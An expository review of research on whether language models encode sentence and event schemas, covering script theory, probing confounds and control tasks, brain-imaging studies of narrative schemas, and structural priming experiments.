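# Whether language models encode sentence schemas and narrative structure as reusable activation patterns

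## What a schema is and what it would mean for a model to encode one

A schema is an abstract structure with slots that different words or events can fill. The sentences "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" are about different things, but both follow the order article, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun, and in both somebody does something at a place. This shared structure is a sentence schema. Stories can share a structure too. In one story, Maya walks to the bakery on the corner, pays for a cheese roll, eats it on the steps and grins. In another, an old sailor finds a stall at the night market, buys noodles with his last coins, empties the bowl standing up and grimaces at the salt. Almost all the wording differs, but in both stories someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. A typical ordered sequence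 of events like this is called an event schema or, in older terminology, a script.

Human readers easily notice both likenesses. Language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another, process the same texts as long lists of numbers. The question is whether those numbers contain a pattern that recurs whenever the frame recurs, whatever the words, and whether the model's predictions depend on that pattern. Fluent output isn't enough to answer this, because a program with separate records of many bakery and market scenes could also finish either story.

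### Bartlett, scripts and story grammars

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the schema a central idea in the study of memory with his book *Remembering* (1932). When people retold stories for him, they made many errors, which tended to be more regular and more conventional than the original. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, conclude from a close reading of the book that Bartlett took schemas to be unconscious mental structures that the mind abstracts from many particular cases. Wagoner, in *The Constructive Mind*, disagrees, arguing that Bartlett was trying to overcome the notion of a knowledge structure that stores information in the head. Research on language models still uses the stored-structure sense, since anyone who looks for a schema inside a network presupposes it.

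The idea was then little used until the mid-1970s, when researchers in artificial intelligence needed a way for programs to fill in what texts leave out. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the script to represent knowledge of everyday situations and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand texts. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* sets out the standard example, a restaurant visit from the customer's side. The script has slots for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and it has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each action creates the conditions for the next. Some steps vary (in a cafeteria the customer simply takes the food), but eating and paying define the script. The script explains why a writer can mention "the waitress" without having introduced one. Schank also noted that the word "restaurant" alone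 should not call up the script, as when a sentence describes a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant. Tests on language models must also distinguish a topic from a sequence of events.

Psychologists soon tested whether people have such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked Stanford students to list what people generally do on familiar occasions. The 33 who wrote about restaurants mentioned actions 730 times in total, and only four of these were actions that no one else listed. In further experiments, readers tended to recall out-of-order actions in their usual order, and they confused actions stated in the text with actions that the script only implied.

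Other researchers proposed that stories have a structure of their own. Rumelhart (1975), in *Notes on a schema for stories*, presented a story grammar, a set of rules that divide a story into parts much as grammar rules divide a sentence into phrases. Mandler and Johnson (1977), in *Remembrance of things parsed*, argued that people form schemas from such structures and rely on them when they store and recall a story. Brewer (1982), in *Plan Understanding, Narrative Comprehension, and Story Schemas*, disputed what experiments on story recall had shown. He and Edward Lichtenstein had played people videotapes of an actor pursuing a simple goal, such as setting up a slide projector. Viewers remembered actions that served the goal better than actions that did not, and they moved misplaced actions back to their normal position. Others had taken essentially the same results as support for story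 grammars, but these viewers had not heard a story, and Brewer attributed the results mostly to people's knowledge of plans.

### Event order, narrativity and emotion

The same confusion could arise in work on language models, where "narrative structure" can mean at least three things. It can mean an event schema, which specifies what happens and in what order. It can mean narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. It can also mean a story's emotional course, which is the suspense, surprise and curiosity a reader feels as the story unfolds.

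A text can follow an event schema perfectly and have little narrativity. *Schemata*, an encyclopedia article by Emmott and Alexander (2011), describes two theories that imply this. According to the narratologist Monika Fludernik, a narrative needs a human or human-like experiencer but doesn't need a plot. According to David Herman, a text is most story-like when it balances the expected against some breach of it, so a text that follows the restaurant script exactly would rank low. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks for narrativity inside models and defines it as the mean of three ratings from 1 to 5, for agency, event sequencing and world building. A text rated 5, 2 and 5 on these scores 4, the same as a text rated 4 on all three, although the first text's events are much less clearly ordered. Activity inside a model that rises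 and falls with the score therefore need not distinguish one sequence of events from another.

A reader's emotions can vary while the character's actions stay the same. Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, based a theory of stories on the reader's feelings. Brewer illustrates it with a character who drives home without difficulty, while the reader knows that the gas line is leaking and the car may explode. Removing the mention of the leak removes the suspense but leaves the driver's actions and their order unchanged. A probe that detects tense passages would therefore not be evidence that a model encodes an event schema, or vice versa.

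### Word classes, constructions and roles

Sentence schemas need a similar division. A word-class template is only a sequence of word classes, such as article, adjective, noun, verb. A grammatical construction pairs a form with a meaning. Construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories associated with Adele Goldberg and Charles Fillmore, among others, treats these pairs as the basic units of language. A role pattern specifies who does what to whom.

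Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, give examples of constructions ranging from a single word ("banana") through the half-open "the X-er, the Y-er" to a pattern made up entirely of slots (subject, verb, object, object), as in "He baked her a muffin". A construction can add meaning that none of its words has. Sneezing does not normally move things, yet "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" means that the foam left the cup. When they translated this sentence with DeepL, the German, Italian and Turkish versions all meant something like "She sneezed her cappuccino's foam".

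Two sentences can agree in one of these respects and differ in another. "He baked her a muffin" and "He called her a genius" have the same word classes in the same order, but in the first she receives a muffin and in the second she is the genius. "The nurse frightened the child" and "The nurse feared the child" also share a template, but the child is afraid in the first and the nurse in the second. "The dog chased the cat" and "It was the cat that the dog chased" have the same roles but different forms. The sentences about the traveler and the fox agree in all three respects, so if a model showed the same internal pattern for both, we could not tell from that pair alone whether the pattern tracked word classes, a construction or roles.

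### Hidden states and activation patterns

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn then computes a new list for every token, using the previous lists for that token and others, so the new list depends on context. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, so it produces 120 hidden states for a sentence of ten tokens, each a list of 768 numbers. In models that generate text from left to right, a hidden state can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it.

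The model makes its prediction from the top layer's hidden state. Sánchez, Conrads and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Schema Networks*, write this step as softmax(W · h), where h is that hidden state and W is a grid of learned weights with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by h gives that word a score. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all words, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

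An activation pattern is a recurring configuration of hidden-state values. It may be a direction along which the values shift together, a region to which they return, or a set of neurons (here, single positions in the hidden state) that stay near fixed values. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two into a "chunk", which consists of a subset of neurons and their average values when a concept is present. A new hidden state belongs to the chunk if its squared distance from those averages, divided by the full length of the hidden state, is below a threshold.

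A schema spans many tokens, but each hidden state belongs to a single token, so researchers have to decide where to look. Some average the hidden states of a whole sentence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of stories by four open models, uses hidden states from every layer at the ends of sentences, where one event may be over and the next not yet begun. The choice matters for negative results, since a pattern missing at the last word of a sentence may be present at the verb.

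### Decodable, reusable, used

Evidence that a model encodes a schema bears on three separate claims. The schema is decodable if a classifier can identify it from the model's hidden states. It is reusable if the same activation pattern appears with new words and topics. It is used if changing the pattern changes the output in the way the schema predicts.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, to tell food-buying stories from others. If all the food-buying stories take place in bakeries and all the others in garages, the probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting bread. Adding market stories to the training set does not remove the problem. The model might have one pattern for buying bread and an unrelated one for buying noodles, and a probe trained on both kinds of story would learn both patterns. The schema would then be decodable even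 though the model had no reusable pattern for it. A probe whose food-buying examples all came from bakeries would provide better evidence if it classified the story of the sailor at his noodle stall as food-buying, but not a story in which he falls asleep beside the stall.

*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which event of Cinderella, or of a routine, a speaker was describing, using only other speakers' words as training data. This design varies the wording but keeps the topic the same. Anyone who tells Cinderella is likely to mention a ball and a slipper, so even perfect accuracy would not show whether a pattern carries over to another story. Sánchez and colleagues caution more generally that successfully probing for a property does not guarantee that the model itself has it.

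Even if the same pattern appears in the bakery, at the market and in stories with quite different food and people, it may have no effect on the model's output. For example, the pattern might be a direction v in the top hidden state h, where adding v to h raises the score of every word in the vocabulary by the same amount. This multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so each word keeps the same probability. A pattern in an earlier layer can also have no effect if later layers don't use it.

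To show that the model uses the pattern, a researcher has to intervene on it. Once the sailor has paid, she could replace the pattern for "bought" with the pattern for "eaten". If the model uses the schema, the next sentence should have him react to the noodles instead of eating them, and the same change should make Maya grin before she has taken a bite. If the text becomes incoherent, or only mentions food more often, the change has altered something other than the schema. Liu and colleagues test reading and intervening separately for narrativity, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* does the same for upcoming events.

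Older experiments on sentences already give evidence of reuse without establishing what is reused. Weissweiler and colleagues describe one in which Bai Li and colleagues (2022) built sentences from four constructions, with no words in common between them, and had an algorithm group the sentences by the models' internal representations. The more training data a model had, the more its sentences were grouped by construction rather than by verb. Shared vocabulary cannot explain this, so it is evidence that the models reuse a pattern. That pattern may be only a template of word classes, since the constructions also differ in the word classes they contain. For example, "Bob cut the bread into the pan" has a preposition and "He baked her a muffin" does not.

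A second experiment in the same review tested the construction in "The bigger, the better". A probe easily distinguished real cases of it from lookalikes, some of which the experimenters had made by reordering the words. The experimenters then gave the models a rule in the form of the construction and asked them to apply it. For example, a reader who learns that the stronger people are, the faster they run, and that Anna is stronger than Ben, can work out that Anna runs faster. None of the models, all from 2022 or earlier, did better than chance on this task.

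The construction was decodable, but the models did not apply its meaning. The pattern may still have helped them predict words. Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that training models to predict missing words rewards learning the construction's form and may seldom require its meaning. A claim that a model uses such a pattern therefore has to specify whether the pattern affects the next word or an answer that depends on the sentence's meaning.

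## How a test can separate structure from wording and topic

To find out whether a model encodes an event schema, researchers usually compare its hidden states on stories that follow the schema with those on stories that don't. The schema could cause a difference in the hidden states, but so could any other feature that differs between the two sets of stories. Such a feature is a confound. It can lead to a false positive, in which the researcher concludes that the model encodes the schema when the hidden states differ only because, for example, some of the stories mention bread.

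### What else can differ between two sets of stories

Vocabulary is the most obvious confound. Stories about buying and eating food contain "paid" and "ate" whatever order the events come in, so a probe can identify these stories from the words alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how well a classifier can do with words alone on a different task, identifying the capabilities that a user's request calls for. Probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, classified 94.0% of the requests correctly. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared in a request got 83.3%.

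A probe can detect topic instead of structure even when the test stories share no words with the training stories. Models tend to give related words such as "roll" and "noodles" similar hidden states, so a probe trained on bakery stories may respond to a market story only because both involve food. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes meant to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If the easy questions all concern events before the end of the model's training data and the hard ones concern later events, the probe can succeed just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

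A test can mistake length for structure, because a story with all four events of a schema tends to be longer than one with two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) had to control for length when studying whether hidden states distinguish test questions for AI systems from ordinary users' requests. The test questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. A probe could have told many of them apart by length alone, so Devbunova selected 1,076 of each with closely matching lengths.

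Hidden states also reflect a token's position in the text. Suppose a researcher always takes the hidden state at the word "ate". This word comes near the end in schema-following stories but may come anywhere in scrambled ones, so a probe that detects late positions will seem to detect the schema.

A probe can use punctuation, too, to identify the stories that follow the schema. If those stories all end with a spoken reaction ("Delicious!") and the others don't, the probe can rely on the quotation marks. It can also rely on genre if the stories that follow the schema are folk tales and the comparison texts are news reports.

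Finally, many researchers have a language model write their test stories, which can add patterns of its own. The model may open every schema-following story with a first name and a time of day, and write flatter sentences in jumbled versions. Devbunova measured the effect of one such pattern. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user requests as formal test items, and it sometimes added answers. Her probe mistook 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites for real test questions before she removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the probe's error, so patterns introduced by the writing model can bias a result in either direction.

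### Crossing topic with event order

A small example shows how a confound can produce a perfect score. Suppose the schema is going to a shop, buying something, using it and reacting. Maya's visit to the bakery follows this schema, and so does a story unrelated to food, in which a courier enters a shoe shop, buys boots, puts them on and winces. A researcher has 40 stories, ten for each combination of topic (food or not) and event order (schema or scrambled). She also has a detector that is supposed to fire when a story follows the schema but actually fires whenever a story is about food.

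If she compares only the schema-following food stories with the scrambled non-food stories, the detector classifies all 20 correctly. On the full set of 40 stories, it classifies 20 correctly, which is no better than chance.

| | Schema order | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Food | fires on all 10: 10 right | fires on all 10: 0 right |
| Not food | silent on all 10: 0 right | silent on all 10: 10 right |

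Crossing topic with order identifies the food detector, but the total score can still mislead. A detector that recognizes the schema only in food stories and never fires on the others gets 30 of 40, the same score as one that works equally well across topics but gets a quarter of the stories wrong. Only the second is evidence of a reusable pattern, and telling them apart requires separate scores for the four cells. A detector that responds to any muddled text, whatever its topic, would get all 40 right without encoding this schema.

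Devbunova ran an experiment with this design, crossing the purpose of a prompt (test question or user request) with its format (a rigid template, such as multiple choice, or free text). She trained a probe in the usual way, on test questions in templates and user requests in free text, and it distinguished the two almost perfectly. But it also labeled 94.5% of the user requests in templates as test questions and failed to recognize any of the test questions in free text, so it had learned to detect the format. Genre is an unlikely explanation, because when she rewrote free-text user requests in an academic tone, the probe labeled almost none of them as test questions.

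She then trained a probe on all four cells. The error on user requests in templates fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognized every test item in free text. This doesn't settle whether the model encodes a prompt's purpose, because crossing controls only for the confounds the researcher has thought to cross. All the user requests, in both formats, came from one collection, ShareGPT, so the new probe may have learned to recognize material from that collection.

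### Reordering the same sentences

The simplest way to hold vocabulary, topic and length constant is to shuffle a story's sentences. A classifier that uses only word counts can't do better than chance at telling the original from the shuffled version, because each word appears equally often in both.

But shuffling also damages coherence. "She eats it on the steps" makes little sense before the story has mentioned a roll, and "then" or "at last" may end up in the opening sentence. If the hidden state reflects an unresolved pronoun, a probe can use that alone to separate the two versions perfectly. The ending can change too. If the original stories all close with a reaction, such as a grin, and most shuffled ones don't, a probe on the last hidden state can succeed by detecting the reaction. Keeping the same final sentence in both versions removes this cue.

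A better control puts the events in another order that also makes sense. People usually eat before paying at a restaurant and pay before eating at a market stall. But some restaurants take payment in advance and some stalls take it afterwards, so a writer can use either order in either setting, with normal sentences and nearly the same words. If a pattern distinguishes these versions, the reason can't be that the events in one are jumbled. How well any control works, including the one used by Wu and colleagues, depends on how closely the control stories match the test stories in everything except the schema.

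### Testing on new topics

Another remedy is to test a probe on topics absent from its training data. A probe that succeeds may still be relying on wording, because some words occur with a schema whatever the topic. For example, texts about buying something in a bakery, a shoe shop or a ferry terminal are all likely to mention paying. Failure is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on too few topics may have learned those topics and missed a schema pattern that does exist.

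An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, tested transfer more strictly, on the models' behavior. They built tasks in which a model translates artificial sentences into a logical notation. Task A and task B had the same grammar but different words. The training examples from task B were of too few kinds to teach a model the full grammar, and the test sentences were longer and built differently. T5, a language model from Google, got 18.7% right after training on task B alone, and 71.9% when it trained on task A first. GPT-2 got 8.0% and 47.9%.

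The gain might have come from punctuation the tasks shared, such as parentheses, or from extra practice of any kind. To check, An and colleagues added a contrast task that kept the words of task A but reversed the word order in the rules for the notation. After training on this task first, T5 scored 16.0% on task B and GPT-2 scored 8.1%, no real improvement over training on task B alone. The gain therefore depended on the shared grammar, which is evidence that these models can be trained to learn a structure in one vocabulary and reuse it in another. The experiment did not test whether they already encode the structure of ordinary stories.

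### Baselines from the text alone

When researchers can't match their texts perfectly, they need to know how much of the result the remaining differences could explain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* proposes counting a probe on hidden states as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given only the text's surface features. In a story study, those features could be word counts, length and punctuation marks. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses strings of three to five characters instead of whole words, which also captures word endings.

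The comparison is more informative on requests with deliberately misleading wording, and *Structured but Silent* included 220 of these. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.5% on them, down from 94.0%, and the word-count classifier scored 38.6%, down from 83.3%. The probe's lead doubled from about 11 points to about 22, but its own drop suggests that it also relied partly on wording. An equivalent test for stories would use one that mentions menus and waiters throughout but in which nobody orders anything.

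Comparing a probe's accuracy across layers also helps. If a probe for a schema did equally well at the first layer and the twentieth, it would more likely be detecting vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions by the type of thinking they demand. Its probes did better than chance at the first layers, which the paper attributes to characteristic wording, and reached 90% at later layers, well above text-only classifiers.

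A probe on hidden states can outperform a word-count classifier without detecting structure, because hidden states are also a better guide to topic. For example, hidden states place "roll" and "noodles" close together, while a word-count classifier treats the two words as unrelated. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for different operations in models' written reasoning and found that its probes outperformed text-only classifiers. It also compared passages with similar wording, which is closer to what a schema test needs.

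### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to memorize the training labels. Each hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so a linear probe (one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results) can nearly always fit any labels to 40 stories. A perfect score on the training stories is no evidence that the hidden states encode structure, so the probe must be tested on new stories.

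Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this flexibility. Their probes assigned word classes to words, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the control task they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. "Rabbit" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

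selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a layer of 1,000 units between input and output scored 97.3% on the real word classes and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real classes but only 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about ELMo because that probe is less able to memorize.

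The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe guess word classes. A probe for schemas could likewise be most accurate at a certain layer because words are easier to identify there, so the peak alone would not show that the layer encodes the schema.

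Some researchers dispute what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random labels even though the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Hidden states that make a word easy to identify also make its arbitrary label easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The results of this method depend less on how the researcher sets up the probe.

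Neither method removes a confound from the stories, so a probe can have high selectivity without detecting a schema. A probe that tells bakery stories from garage stories only by detecting bread gets 100% of new ones right with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones, a selectivity of 50 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as an indication that the hidden states encode the property being probed, but that inference is too strong for a schema test.

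Researchers can, however, design the arbitrary labels around a confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Earlier states worked more often than later ones, so a probe might have detected only position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also compares its control probes with predictions from position alone. On a bracket-matching task, those predictions scored 24.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about that level, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

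### Restaurant and airport stories in the brain

Brain researchers faced most of these problems before they became pressing in work on language models. In *Representation of Real-World Event Schemas during Narrative Perception*, Baldassano, Hasson and Norman (2018) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to scan people as they followed 16 stories of about three minutes each. Eight stories were set in restaurants and eight in airports. Every restaurant story had the same four events: entering and going to a table, sitting with the menu, ordering and waiting, and eating. In the airport stories, people entered the building, passed security, waited at the gate and took their seats on the plane.

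Almost everything else varied. The restaurant stories included scenes from *Pulp Fiction* and *Mr. Bean*, and the genres ranged from science fiction to thriller. For each script, participants watched four stories as film clips and heard an actor read the other four. The analysis covered 44 people, of whom 31 were given the intact stories and 13 were given scrambled versions.

The researchers split the 31 people at random into two groups and calculated each group's average activity pattern for every event, separately for several brain regions. They then compared stories event by event. With r for the correlation between two patterns, the similarity of stories A and B was

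s(A, B) = ¼ [r(A₁, B₁) + r(A₂, B₂) + r(A₃, B₃) + r(A₄, B₄)],

where A₁ is the pattern for the first event of A in one group and B₁ the pattern for the first event of B in the other. The schema effect is the average similarity of stories with the same script minus the average similarity of stories with different scripts. To see how large an effect could arise by accident, they shuffled the script labels among the stories and recalculated it many times.

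Stories with the same script produced more similar patterns in six brain regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex. The effect held when the researchers compared film clips only with spoken stories, so shared images or an actor's voice cannot explain it. The auditory cortex, which processes sound, showed no significant effect. When the researchers averaged each story into one pattern instead of four, the effect was much weaker and no longer significant in any region. A study of language models that averages hidden states over whole stories could miss a schema in the same way.

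They also had a program use activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to identify the script of stories it had not trained on, without telling it where each event began and ended. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results don't yet separate script from setting, because all the ordering scenes involve menus and all the security scenes involve queues. A region that responded to each scene's usual contents would show the same effect. To test this, the researchers showed the 13 people in the second group the same clips in the wrong order and compared their patterns for each type of event with those of the main group. Scrambling significantly weakened the schema effect only in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100). Masís-Obando, Norman and Baldassano (2022), in *Schema representations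 in distinct brain networks support narrative memory*, later described it as the only region they had examined that was sensitive to the order of events. But each scrambled sequence combined clips from four different stories, so the characters and the plot changed about every 45 seconds. The effect may be weaker because the events were out of order, because the story kept changing, or both.

De Soares, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Top-down attention shifts behavioral and neural event boundaries in narratives*, separated social script from setting by crossing four scripts (a breakup, a proposal, a business deal, a romantic first meeting) with four places (restaurant, airport, grocery store, lecture hall) to make 16 stories. Two proposals could therefore share a sequence of events but happen in different places. The medial prefrontal cortex as a whole showed a significant effect of the social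 script but not of the place, while the angular gyrus, further back in the brain, showed both. Setting cannot explain the effect of the social scripts, although proposals may still share details such as rings and nervous pauses.

Researchers could run the same tests on language models. The eight spoken stories from the restaurant and airport study are public, and their transcripts total 3,788 words, according to *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*.

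### A checklist for studies of schemas

These questions apply to any claim that a model encodes a sentence schema or an event schema:

- Do the texts being compared match in words, topic, length, punctuation and genre? If they don't, how well does a classifier do with those features alone?
- Does the schema occur with several topics, and each topic with and without the schema? Are there separate results for each combination?
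- Does the pattern carry over to topics and words that played no part in finding it?
- Is the control text as coherent as the original, or merely broken?
- Do the hidden states come from comparable positions, after similar final words?
- Who or what wrote the texts, and did the same writer produce both sets?
- How well does the same probe learn arbitrary labels?
- If the researchers changed or removed part of the model's activity, did they compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size?

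## What models' word predictions show about sentence structure

If a model has a reusable pattern for a sentence schema, a sentence with that schema should affect how the model continues, even when the continuation uses quite different words. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1980s and call it structural priming. For example, people who have just read "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" become more likely to say "The guest threw the lady the pot", while reading "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" makes them more likely to say "The guest threw the pot to the lady". The sentence they read is called the prime, and the sentence they say is called the target.

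Linguists call "the guest threw the lady the pot" a double-object form and "the guest threw the pot to the lady" a prepositional-object form. In both, the guest throws the pot and the lady receives it, so priming of one form over the other is evidence about form, not about who does what to whom. Researchers can test for this priming using only the probabilities the model gives to words, without examining its hidden states.

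### Measuring the effect

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, introduced the measure and the test sentences on which much of the later work builds. They define the priming effect for a target sentence as

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime).

Both terms use the same target, and the two primes use the same nouns and verb, so a difference can't come from the target's length or rare words, or from the topic of the prime. P is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the target in turn. It is around 10⁻¹⁸ for these sentences, but only the ratio of the two values matters.

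Suppose a model gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Target | After "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" | After "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor sent the tea to the band" | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| "The professor sent the band the tea" | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The matching prime makes the prepositional-object target 1.5 times as likely as the other prime does, and the double-object target four times as likely. The priming effect is the natural logarithm of each ratio, so it is log(3/2) = 0.41 for the prepositional-object target and log(4/1) = 1.39 for the double-object target.

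Both rows are necessary. If the 2 in the top row were a 6, the double-object effect would still be 1.39, but the prepositional-object effect would be log(3/6) = −0.69. The double-object prime would then favor both targets, so the model would not be responding to a match in form. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and do not count it as evidence of structure.

### Results from GPT-2 and its contemporaries

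Their collection, PRIME-LM, contains about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, which a program built from templates. It covers the two forms above, as well as actives ("The nurse purchased the beer") and passives ("The beer was purchased by the nurse"). The core set has 1,500 targets for each of the four forms and ten primes for each target. Prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and the researchers used records of people's word associations to exclude pairs with associated words. If the prime has "a", the target has "the", and if the prime has "for", the target has "to".

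The researchers tested eleven models from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families. Most showed some priming for most of the four forms, but only the two largest GPT-2 models showed it for all of them. In the smallest DialoGPT model, a passive prime made an active target more likely than an active prime did.

For GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more probable than the non-matching prime did in 60.5% of active pairs, 81.0% of passive pairs, 65.4% of prepositional-object pairs and 72.1% of double-object pairs. If sentence form had no effect, each figure would be about 50%. The effect is real but inconsistent across pairs.

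Priming in GPT-2 Large also weakened as the prime moved further from the target. The researchers tested this by placing the prime at different points among filler sentences such as "you might come", keeping the total length the same. The effect fell sharply for the double-object and prepositional-object forms but remained fairly strong for actives and passives. Priming rose steadily as the number of matching primes went from one to five. But the researchers always compared these with a single non-matching prime, rather than an equal number, so some of the rise could come from having more text before the target.

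### Function words and local word order

These results don't necessarily show that the models represent the structure of a whole sentence, because the forms also differ in their function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and in the order of neighboring words. After "a pie for an attorney", a model might merely predict another preposition.

In the core set, double-object and prepositional-object primes share no words with their targets, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation for those sentences. Passive primes and targets have to share "by", so repetition may partly explain why passives had the highest percentage. The effect grew when primes and targets could share all their function words, and for active and double-object sentences it grew more than it did with a shared verb. Sinclair and colleagues point out that function words do not seem to drive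 priming in people.

Word classes are harder to rule out as an explanation for the priming effect. Each matching prime in the core set has the same sequence of word classes as its target, and a model may treat "for" and "to" as similar, much as it does "roll" and "noodles". The researchers therefore lengthened some of the noun phrases, so that "A lady with a red bag chased a minister" might precede a target with only short noun phrases. The effect shrank in several conditions but stayed positive in all of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents some hierarchical structure, in which "a lady with a red bag" fills the same slot as "a lady".

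This control still leaves a local cue. In these double-object sentences, a noun always comes directly before an article, as in "bought an attorney from Spain a pie", which never happens in the prepositional-object sentences. A model that tracked only whether a noun was followed by an article could show priming with these two forms, however long the noun phrases were.

Results with nonsensical primes are evidence against a purely local explanation. "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" has the same function words and order of word classes as a sensible sentence, so if these caused the whole effect, nonsense should prime just as well. In GPT-2 Large, the effect turned negative for active and prepositional-object sentences and shrank for passive and double-object ones. This result is also evidence against a sentence schema that works independently of meaning. Sinclair and colleagues review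 experiments in which nonsensical sentences primed people about as strongly as sensible ones.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, a later paper by three of the same researchers (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair), also found that the words in the sentences affect priming. It reports stronger priming when the prime contains rarer elements and when the prime and target are lexically related.

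### Newer models that finish the sentence

The models in the 2021 study are now old, and none of them had to produce a sentence. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven newer models a prime and the start of a second sentence, such as "The student sent the", and counted how often the completions took each form. The models included versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The largest had about nine billion parameters (learned weights), which is still small by current standards.

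All seven models produced the matching form more often after an unrelated prime than with no prime or after a neutral one such as "Roger is lucky". They also produced each form more often after a matching prime than after a prime of the opposite form. This second comparison is stricter because both primes describe somebody giving something to somebody.

Prepositional objects gained more in absolute terms, but double objects gained more relative to their starting rate. The relative result fits the inverse frequency effect, in which a less expected form primes more strongly. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) uses this effect to test whether models learn from a prompt as if correcting errors in their predictions.

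Letting models complete sentences freely brings back some of the confounds that fixed targets exclude. A model can repeat the prime's preposition, and completions that matched the prime's form did reuse more of its words. Pucci and colleagues labeled the forms with a trained classifier, which agreed with human labels on 86% to 90% of the completions they checked by hand, but most of those completions had neither form. Only half of the EuroLLM-1.7B completions that the classifier labeled prepositional-object really had that form. If a prime with "to" leads a model to write any phrase with "to", the classifier's errors could look like priming.

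Pucci and colleagues note that about 70% of the matching completions were longer than their primes, as evidence that the models did more than copy a sequence of word classes. But a longer sentence can still contain the copied sequence, for example with "last week" added at the end. The researchers also cite a 2026 comparison with human data, led by Sinclair, in which models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words. They suggest that repeated words may affect models more than people.

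### Priming across languages

Primes in another language are a stronger control for repeated words. The Dutch sentence "De man gaf een boek aan de vrouw" has the same form as its English translation, "The man gave a book to the woman", but uses "aan" instead of "to". If the Dutch prepositional sentence makes an English prepositional-object target more likely than a Dutch double-object sentence does, the model cannot be relying on a repeated "to".

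Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found priming in all their tests within one language and in most of their tests across languages. They conclude that the models have grammatical representations shared across languages. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) reports that a 2024 study found transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and most current language models, to be better at cross-language priming than older recurrent networks.

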